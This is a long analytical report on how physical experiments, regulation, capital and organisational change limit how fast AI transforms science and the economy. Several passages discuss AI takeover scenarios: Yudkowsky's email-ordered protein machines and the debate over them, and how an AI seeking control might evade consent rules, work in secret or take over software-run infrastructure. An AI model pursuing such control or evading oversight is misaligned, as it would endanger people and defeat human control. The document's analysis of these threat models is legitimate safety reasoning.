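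### Software, capital and permission

Most of the 16 years between the desert race and the Phoenix service went into developing the software and showing that it was safe. Waiting for permission can't explain much of that delay, because Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until two years after Arizona explicitly allowed such cars. Cotra also thinks software was the main obstacle. Better AI would shorten this kind of delay more than other kinds, since a system that reasoned well about unfamiliar situations would need fewer examples of each. The company would still have to drive many miles to show that the system was safe.

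California's permits came almost three years after the Phoenix service opened, but permitting accounts for only part of that gap, since San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on than a Phoenix suburb's. Safer software can win over regulators who worry about crashes, but it can't help with rules that have other aims. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, which IFR (2026) says restricts importing and selling some of them. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of that year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A more capable Chinese robot may therefore be no easier for an American buyer to import.

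Capital has mattered more since the software began to work. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion in 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that besides cars, the company needs staff to help stuck cars remotely and depots to charge and maintain the fleet. Better software would reduce the need for remote help and make investors more willing to lend, but depots would still take time to build.

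Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To go from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months, it would have to double its fleet about every six months. If it succeeds, the delay between working software and wide deployment will look much shorter than the wait for the software. Binder expects AGI to spread in only a few years, which he calls a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when it will arrive. Lee thinks that once a humanoid prototype has all the abilities of a person, it would take 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

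Waymo's record so far fits Lee's view better, since it had only 4,000 cars six years after its Phoenix service opened. But some of that delay came from software, which was still improving during those years. Binder assumes that AI will already be as capable as people when the build-out starts, which would remove much of the delay Waymo faced. Technicians, depots and permits would still take time, as would finding out how long humanoids' joints last.

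## Experiments and other steps that take real time

Finding out how long a robot's joints last is slow because some of them have to wear out first. Suppose a buyer wants joints that survive five years of single shifts, or about 12,500 hours of use. A test rig running day and night takes 17 months to reach that, however skilled the joint's designer was. Testing more joints at once helps less than the total hours suggest. A hundred joints running for a little over five days also add up to 12,500 hours, but none of them has run for even a week, so the test can't reveal wear.

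Engineers can shorten such tests by running the joint hotter. As a rule of thumb, many kinds of chemical ageing double in speed with every 10°C rise, so an extra 30°C might cut 17 months to about two. But the heat may also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. To find out, someone has to compare the quick test with joints that aged normally.

Biology also limits how fast experiments can go. Human cells in a dish divide roughly once a day, so growing a million from one takes about three weeks. The bacterium *E. coli* can do it in seven hours, but that helps only if the question can be studied in bacteria. To learn whether a drug adds five years to people's lives, researchers have to follow patients for years.

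### Amodei's five limits

Economists ask how much more a firm would produce with one more worker or machine. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he suggests five things that could similarly limit what extra intelligence achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
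- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out some actions and slow down others.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The third limit is severe in chaotic systems. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

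Amodei expects AI systems smarter than Nobel prizewinners to eventually find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing some animal experiments with experiments on cells. He guesses that they would make biology's major discoveries at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and some have to be done one after another.

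The tenfold figure depends on his view that more talented researchers could have made many past discoveries sooner. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He says biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The history supports him less than this suggests, because in 1987 biologists had noticed only some odd repeated DNA. In 2007 an experiment first showed that this DNA protects bacteria from viruses, and the editing tool followed five years later. Smarter researchers might have shortened both gaps, but part of the first was spent sequencing enough DNA for the pattern to make sense.

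### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that they can share. The formula that now bears his name applies to any project:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k),

where p is the share of the time that can be sped up, k is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole project.

A ten-year project with three years of thinking and seven of trials has a p of 0.3. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years and S is 1.37. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would take seven years and S would be 1.43. The first tenfold improvement therefore saves 2.7 of the three years that faster thinking could save.

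Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses Amdahl's law to compare fields. He guesses that AI could speed up about 90 per cent of the work in pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold gain. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 per cent, which allows a gain of about 1.4 times, because manufacturers still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets. These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Duraisamy also accepts that they could change once AI is good enough, and the gains depend heavily on them.

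### Fewer trials, or several at once

The calculation above keeps the seven years of trials fixed. Suppose they are seven one-year trials, run one after another. Better designs might make half of them unnecessary, or a richer laboratory might run several at once.

| Change | Thinking | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
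| Instant thinking | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Instant thinking, half the trials | 0 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.86 |
| Instant thinking, seven trials in three rounds | 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 3.33 |
| Instant thinking, all seven trials at once | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

The last row applies only if no trial depends on another's result. In general, the minimum time for a project is the number of rounds that must run one after another, multiplied by the length of a round. More money can buy more trials per round, but reducing the number of rounds usually takes better judgement about what to test.

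A puzzle shows how much that judgement can save. One of 1,000 ingredients makes a reaction work, and the chemist doesn't know which. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments. If the chemist can mix ingredients without spoiling the reaction, testing half of them together shows which half contains the right one, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it in at most ten tests. The chemist could instead number the ingredients in binary and put those whose first digit is 1 into the first mixture, those whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on. This also takes ten mixtures, but they can all be tested at once. Real experiments are noisier, and ingredients interfere with each other, so the savings are smaller.

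Some evidence suggests that language models choose experiments well. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour, measuring the result after each attempt. It made 48 attempts in each of six runs. A language model reached the target in fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. But mixing dyes is a very easy problem, and a language model's training data already includes a lot about colour.

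### The dispute over trial and error

If judgement can reduce the number of experiments, a sufficiently capable AI might need hardly any. In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that could order custom proteins by email and use them to build microscopic machines that kill everyone. *Contra EY*, a reply published a week later, objects that this assumes the machines would work without years of failed attempts. It predicts that such a new physical technology would take at least 30 years to develop, however intelligent the designer.

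The figure comes from the history of engineering. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both teams built on decades of earlier work. New technologies took much longer. Aircraft took 27 years to go from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production, by *Contra EY*'s count, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis.

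These periods are a poor measure of how much experimenting was necessary. As one commenter on the essay points out, for much of the time few people were working on the problem, or they were waiting for better materials. The length of each period also depends on the starting date chosen. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. The fast projects may be the better guide for an AI that starts with everything people have already learned, at least when the new machine resembles old ones.

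Simulation can replace some physical trials, but for some problems it requires an impractical amount of computation. One example is turbulence, the irregular swirling in fast-moving air or water. The computation needed to simulate every swirl grows with roughly the cube of the flow's Reynolds number, which increases with the flow's speed and size. A flow with ten times the Reynolds number therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation. In chemistry, the computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Predicting when a metal part will crack is also hard, because the timing can depend on a flaw too small for the maker to have noticed.

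Engineers use approximations instead, and run experiments to find where they fail. The commenter who questioned *Contra EY*'s timescales also suggests that a designer who can't predict how some proteins behave could build with more predictable ones. I think this is the best argument against the 30-year estimate, because an inventor needs only one design that works. An AI would still need experiments to learn which predictions to trust.

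Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It produces in seconds a structure that might once have taken a doctorate to find. Duraisamy answers that the data it was trained on probably took 100,000 years of doctoral work, and that AI weather forecasts also rely on more than 50 years of measurements and simulators. *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) adds that many important problems in chemistry have no comparable dataset and no clear measure of success.

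AlphaFold has also overcome some of its limits quickly. *Contra EY* pointed out in 2022 that it couldn't handle proteins bound to metals or other small molecules, and two years later AlphaFold 3 was predicting many of those structures. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that a model can replace an experiment that people have already done many thousands of times, but much weaker evidence that a model can replace one nobody has done.

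Some readers of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* think even he overestimates how much the physical world will slow AI. In an online discussion of the essay, one asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way around most of the bottlenecks he describes, given far more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any subject. This is a fair objection to a claim that they are unavoidable, but it gives no reason to expect a way around any particular bottleneck, or to think that finding one would take few experiments.

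### A month in an AI-run laboratory

AI systems have begun to run real experiments, which gives a better idea of where the time goes. In October 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon model and Molecule.one's AI platform, Maria, to find a useful new reaction. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, the project began on 2 October, and within three days the system had proposed a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks of drugs.

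On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted. Robots started work two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that. The nitrogen atom had not moved. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in almost all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without that pair had worked. For the next round, the team replaced the faulty ingredient, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. By 1 November, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

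Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the whole project took 31 days and calls it near-autonomous. A planner a thousand times faster would have saved half an hour of that time, while one that noticed the incompatible ingredients could have saved most of the first round. Better judgement would therefore have helped far more than speed in this case.

An earlier project with the same laboratory took longer but reported more about its results. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 suggested an additive for a reaction chemists use to make drugs. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product, rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, and 11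 gave higher yields with the additive.

A single chemist running three reactions per working day would need about 13 years to complete 10,080 reactions. The project took three months, but much of the time saved came from the robots and tiny reaction volumes, which would have allowed thousands of reactions at once even if a person had come up with the idea. People also chose which four of the model's proposals to test, corrected the plans and prepared materials.

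A project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks also ran many experiments in few rounds. OpenAI says that in six rounds GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells. The resulting paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40 per cent lower cost per gram than the best earlier method.

These laboratories still need people. A Chinese system called AutoDNA carried out 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read it back without error, but *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that people restock its supplies and maintain the machines. Checking the results can also take longer than producing them. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported making dozens of new materials in days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials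 were new, and a correction followed.

A Google scientist quoted in *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025) says the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing them, because AI can produce thousands of ideas and no laboratory can test them all. By that reasoning, laboratory capacity is still the limit, and good choices are valuable because experiments are scarce.

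### Trials in patients

Chemists can run thousands of reactions on a plate, but a drug eventually has to be given to people. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The statistics support him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial comparing it with a placebo needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

patients in each group, where δ is the average benefit and σ measures how much patients vary. If the benefit is a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 patients. If it is four times as large, 25 are enough. An AI that designed much better drugs could therefore make trials smaller, and hospitals would recruit the patients sooner.

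Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. As with driverless cars, rare harms take a lot of testing to rule out. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, that suggests only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. Showing this takes just as many patients when the drug is more effective, and patients must be followed for five years to detect harm that takes that long to appear.

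AI-discovered drugs have so far done well in phase I trials, which mainly test safety. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. Only ten molecules had got that far, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. A higher success rate would mean fewer trials for each drug that works, but each trial would take as long as before.

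Testing rentosertib, an experimental treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has taken longer than discovering it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to attack and the molecule to attack it with, and says it took about 18 months to get a candidate drug, which it announced in early 2021. The phase II results appeared in *Nature Medicine* more than four years later, in June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on average at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. That is encouraging, but each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, and later trials for this disease usually follow patients for about a year.

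### Physical minimums, habits and rules

Some laboratory delays that look physical come from the skill needed to operate the equipment rather than from the equipment's speed. A researcher at IIT Delhi says in NDTV's *IIT Delhi Researchers Develop AI Agent Capable Of Conducting Real Experiments* that adjusting an atomic force microscope used to take a whole day, and an AI agent now does it in seven to ten minutes.

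Better equipment can shorten other steps. One American laboratory made and measured 120 samples of a light-emitting material in 12 hours by running the reactions in tiny moving droplets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية*. Intelligence helps people invent such equipment, but they then have to build it.

People often mistake a customary waiting time for a physical limit. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, but it goes on hardening for much longer, and some cements are strong enough within a few days. The chemistry takes time, but engineers could change the 28-day convention if they had a reliable earlier test.

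The COVID-19 vaccines show how the different delays combine. If Moderna's first batch had taken no time to make, the vaccine would have arrived only about six weeks earlier. Amodei says regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and argues that two should have been enough. But Moderna's volunteers had their two doses 28 days apart, and the trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second. That would have left two or three weeks of a two-month trial for enough people in the placebo group to catch the disease. American regulators also wanted a typical volunteer to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. They could have waived that rule, but a two-month trial would probably also have required deliberately infecting volunteers.

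An AI system seeking control could ignore rules about consent and approval, which a drug company can't. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and for effects to appear, and it might have to do so in secret. One commenter on *Contra EY* expects an AI with willing human partners to do research much faster than people do, but thinks secrecy could be a big constraint. Running thousands of experiments at once requires laboratories, supplies and staff, which are hard to hide.

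## Laws, organisations and the spread of technology

People created many of the barriers to automation and can remove them, just as American regulators could have waived the two months of follow-up they wanted for COVID-19 vaccines. Biological limits are different, since nobody could have made volunteers' immune systems respond sooner. How long a human-made barrier lasts depends on who has to agree to remove it and what those people would lose.

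### Who can remove each barrier

A legislature can repeal a licensing law in one vote but rarely has much reason to, because licence holders care a great deal about the law and customers hardly notice it. In the United States each state licenses its own plumbers, nurses and doctors, so a company that wants software to do licensed work nationwide may need a separate decision from each of the fifty. A temporary waiver is quicker, and in January 2026 Utah used one to let Doctronic's software renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor signing each one.

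The agency that approves a product for safety can often change its tests within months or a few years, but knowing what to test is harder. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is that the behaviour of complex models is hard to check. One of their examples is the sepsis tool that failed in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so during testing its predictions relied partly on diagnoses doctors were already considering.

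If software misses a gas leak, someone has to pay for the damage, and a heating firm won't rely on the software until it knows who. Courts settle that only after an accident and a lawsuit, which takes years. Legislators can assign liability in advance, and an insurer can decide at the next annual renewal whether to cover work done by software.

A union and an employer can rewrite a labour contract whenever both agree, though they usually wait until it expires. The union will want something in return for accepting automation. In 1960, employers on the US West Coast agreed to pay about $29 million into a fund for dockworkers in exchange for much more freedom to bring in machines.

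No single person or body can reverse the public's refusal to accept a technology. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, and more than half of EU countries ban even that. In the United States, over 90 per cent of maize is genetically modified. But people can change their minds quickly about a product they can try, as the demand for robotaxi rides suggests.

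Managers can redesign their own firm without a regulator's permission, but such redesigns may still be among the slowest changes, because managers first have to find out what the new organisation should look like. The best-studied example is the electrification of American factories.

### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light (figures from the economic historian Paul David, cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Devine (1983) puts the motors' share at about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done so little for measured productivity.

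A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand near a shaft, the walls had to be strong enough to support it, and a repair in one department could stop the whole plant. When owners first electrified, they often kept the shafts and belts and added electric motors, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came later, from putting a separate motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and shut down one section without stopping the others.

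Owners of working steam factories had a good reason to delay switching to electricity. If an old steam factory costs $100 a day to run, and an electric one would cost $70 a day to run plus $50 a day for the new building and machines, the owner does better to keep the steam factory. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay the $50 either way, so electricity would be the better choice at $120 a day, compared with $150 for steam. The new system therefore spreads mainly as old factories wear out or growing demand calls for new ones. It spreads faster only if its full cost falls below the running cost of the old system.

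David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that output in US manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, before most of the surge. Electric motors evidently did little to raise productivity until owners also rebuilt their factories around them.

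Electricity prices and wages, as well as the need to redesign factories, affected how quickly industry electrified. Utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, as large power stations and regional networks replaced small local ones. A factory owner who stayed with steam in 1900 may therefore have been right that electricity was too expensive. Wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices over the decade to 1920, as war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and this encouraged firms to use labour better.

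David defended the comparison between electrification and computers in a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, against sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. I think electrification is convincing evidence that a new tool can need a new kind of workplace before its benefits appear. It is much weaker evidence that AI will also take 40 years, because a law firm can use a language model without anyone first building a power network or tearing down a factory.

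### Four stages with separate speeds

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on David's account and divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages. Developers invent a method that gives AI a new capability, companies build products from it, people and firms start to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a capability and an AI code editor as an example of a product. The early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with the editor. Adaptation would come when software is so cheap to write that everyone has custom programs.

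Different things limit the speed of each stage. Making a capability into a reliable product takes trials with real users, because some failures only appear in use. Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work and learn where the product fails. Adaptation can require many organisations to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious.

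They conclude that large economic effects will take decades even if AI improves very quickly. They don't expect AI capabilities to stop improving, so they don't count a disappointing new model as evidence for their position or a breakthrough as evidence against it. Even if an AI could improve its own design, doing so would not remove external limits. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve such self-improvement.

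The main question is whether more capable AI would speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence on this is mixed. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But they say use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, so a change to the product removed much of the barrier almost at once.

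Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise a survey from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults three years after going on sale, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more and that its owners may have used it more. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, rejects the comparison and objects that surveys of adults miss AI that companies build into their own systems. I think the critique is right about the surveys, because an AI agent that answers a firm's customers doesn't appear in any adult's account of their own working hours.

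### Adoption and output in 2026

Surveys of firms avoid part of that problem. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That is about six percentage points a year, compared with nearly three for electricity's share of factory power in the 1920s. However, the AI figure counts any firm that uses AI, even very little, whereas the electricity figure measures how much of the power was electric. At six points a year, AI would still need about ten years to reach 80 per cent of firms.

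Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, finds that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

David's account of electric motors suggests one explanation for flat profits, which is that firms have adopted AI but not yet reorganised their work around it. Competition could also explain them. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, prices may fall, leaving profits unchanged while customers gain. A third explanation is that much of the new work cancels out. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that in legal services, competition turns the productivity gains from AI into an arms race, as when lawyers on each side send longer documents for the other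 side to read. Since all three explanations are compatible with flat profits, flat profits are weak evidence about whether AI is making the economy more productive.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of new software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Amdahl's law gives a rough explanation for the smaller rise in releases. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent when coding was about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it and getting others to approve it. This is only an illustration, because the amount of code people write is a poor measure of how fast they work. The lack of a rise in downloads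 suggests that limited demand for new software is a further constraint.

The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI adoption feels "surprisingly slow" given what the technology can do. According to the blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities argued in February 2026 that even if AI helps to build better AI, each firm's adoption doesn't necessarily make the next firm adopt sooner.

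### Housing, health, energy and transport

The economist Eli Dourado argued in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023) that AI could change daily life as much as the internet did and still do little for productivity. Housing, health, energy and transport make up much of the economy. He thinks rules hold these sectors back more than a lack of intelligence does.

Housing fits the argument best. If a city permits 500 new homes a year, better architects and robot bricklayers will make each home cheaper to build, but the city will still get 500. Buyers won't necessarily pay less, either. The numbers of buyers and homes haven't changed, so most of the saving goes to whoever owns the land with permission to build.

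Energy projects can also spend longer waiting for permission than under construction. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and began building it in 2023, after years of reviews, route changes and objections. An AI system could help by drafting an environmental review in a day, but it couldn't make a landowner or a court agree.

Better technology sometimes weakens a rule by removing the reason for it. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. In January 2025 the company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no sonic boom reached the ground, and that June the president ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban. Better technology is much less likely to weaken zoning rules, since people who object to having new neighbours will still object if the houses are well designed.

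### Radiologists and scan-reading software

Health care offers a better test of Dourado's argument, because software has been able to read some scans for years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that their employment and pay were still rising in 2026. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says there is still no job from 2022 that AI can do from start to finish without supervision.

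Rules partly explain why radiology still relies on doctors. US regulators have cleared hundreds of radiology programs, but nearly all of them assist a doctor, who remains responsible for the report. Europe went further in 2022, when a program called ChestLink got approval to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist, yet European hospitals are still short of radiologists.

Permission alone therefore doesn't remove the need for the doctor. Each program typically looks for a few conditions, and it may do worse in a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in its training data. Radiologists also spend only part of their time reading scans, 36 per cent in a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. If software did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could handle at most 56 per cent more work, and doctors order more scans when they become cheaper and quicker.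 Radiology supports Dourado's claim that intelligence isn't the only limit, but the rules seem to matter less there than they do in housing.

### The dockworkers' contract

In 1993, Rotterdam opened a port terminal where driverless vehicles carried containers between the ships and automated cranes. About three decades later, in October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly to keep such equipment out. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then won a contract that lasts until September 2030. Under it, employers may not install fully automated equipment and can add semi-automated cranes only if they also add jobs.

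Better robots won't change that contract before 2030. In this report's terms, the contract is a delay, although the union could extend it by winning the same clause again. Dockworkers have unusual bargaining power because a strike stops trade along a whole coast and shippers can't easily reroute their goods.

It is less clear how much difference the contract makes. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008, and since then only a few terminals, in Los Angeles and Long Beach, have automated much of their work. The International Transport Forum found that automated terminals had only about 4 per cent of the world's container capacity in 2021 and were generally no more productive than ordinary ones. Most ports that didn't automate were free to do so and apparently thought it wasn't worth the money. Better AI could make it worthwhile, and employers would then have more to offer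 dockworkers in return for their consent, as they did in 1960.

### When competition removes a rule

Damon Binder expects competition to weaken rules that block profitable automation, because a firm or country that automates first can undercut the others, which then have to follow or lose business. Second Thoughts describes a similar process, in which cautious firms lose customers to small companies, lightly regulated countries, or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws.

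Foreign competition pushes governments to allow automation most strongly when the goods can be shipped. A country that forbids automated car factories will import cars from one that allows them, and its government will come under pressure to change the law. That pressure is weak for anything customers have to buy locally. A hospital in Ohio doesn't lose patients to an automated one in Shenzhen, and no foreign builder can put up flats in a city that won't permit them. Even with traded goods, the pressure can fail for a long time. Europe imports large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed but has still kept its own farmers from growing it.

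Competition should lead manufacturers to automate well before regulated sectors such as housing and medicine do. If those sectors are large enough, they could still slow the economy as a whole.

### A lightly regulated industry

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra accepts that the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, will determine how long AI takes to replace every last job. She is more worried about the first place where something explosive could happen, which may be the AI companies themselves. Few rules govern how they use AI in their own research, and they don't need customers' consent. They might therefore apply AI almost entirely to building better AI for a few years, and the rest of the world would see little effect until a much more capable system arrived.

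Narayanan answers that the effect on everyone else will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. But he agrees that he would change many of his views if AI systems at those companies took on the work of team leaders, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. Cotra's point holds for the first of the four stages, and perhaps for some of the second, since software companies can also build and release their own products quickly. It doesn't show that a hospital would adopt the resulting system faster. For that, the system would also have to be capable enough to learn a hospital's work with little practice there. Narayanan says that this kind of successful transfer from games and simulations to messy real tasks would count strongly against his view.

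### Tools that fit the old workplace

The last reply is that AI can spread faster than earlier machines did, because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, with no wiring or delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one step, but they think it has sped up the whole process only slightly. People who got the internet in the 1990s waited years for prices to fall and meanwhile learned to use it at work or at a friend's house, whereas people now get access to AI before they have learned to use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's account it took roughly another year to reach 200 million.

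*Second Thoughts* suggests a more important difference. Factories had to change to suit the electric motor, whereas a capable AI system might adapt itself to the job. It could read a firm's existing files, use the same screens as the staff and ask a colleague when something was unclear. New employees already do this, so firms can hire people in weeks without redesigning the company. If AI systems become that flexible, David's history will be a poor guide to office work. I think this is the most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it would make the third and fourth stages depend on capability. Flexibility would not help where the obstacle is another person's consent. For example, however well an AI system fits into a radiology department, it can't sign the report until a regulator allows it.

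In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter that someone who wants to cause harm with AI doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but an AI system seeking control could also ignore the rules on adopting AI. Those rules could still slow it down indirectly. If ports, hospitals and power companies have kept people in charge of most decisions, fewer of them would already run on software that the system could take over.

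## How unautomated tasks limit total output

Slow sectors such as housing and medicine hold back the whole economy more if people still want a lot of what they provide once everything else is cheap. Economists have debated this effect since the 1960s, when they were concerned about orchestras.

### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they would take other work if they were still offered 1820s wages. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This effect is called cost disease. When productivity rises in some activities but not in others, the others become relatively more expensive, and they take up a growing share of spending if people keep buying them.

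Suppose a new boiler takes ten hours of factory work to make and ten hours of a heating engineer's time to install in place of the old one, all at the same wage. If factories become ten times as productive, the whole job takes 11 hours instead of 20, and the engineer's share of the cost rises from half to 91 per cent. Another tenfold improvement in the factory would save less than an hour. The same workforce can now supply almost twice as many new boilers, but only if most of the factory workers become heating engineers.

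The limit resembles Amdahl's law, but an economy can ease it when workers move to the slow tasks and customers buy less of whatever has become expensive. A single project may not have these options.

### The task model

Growth economists usually write this as

Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and the integral takes an average over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to the others, the economy uses about σ per cent less of it relative to them.

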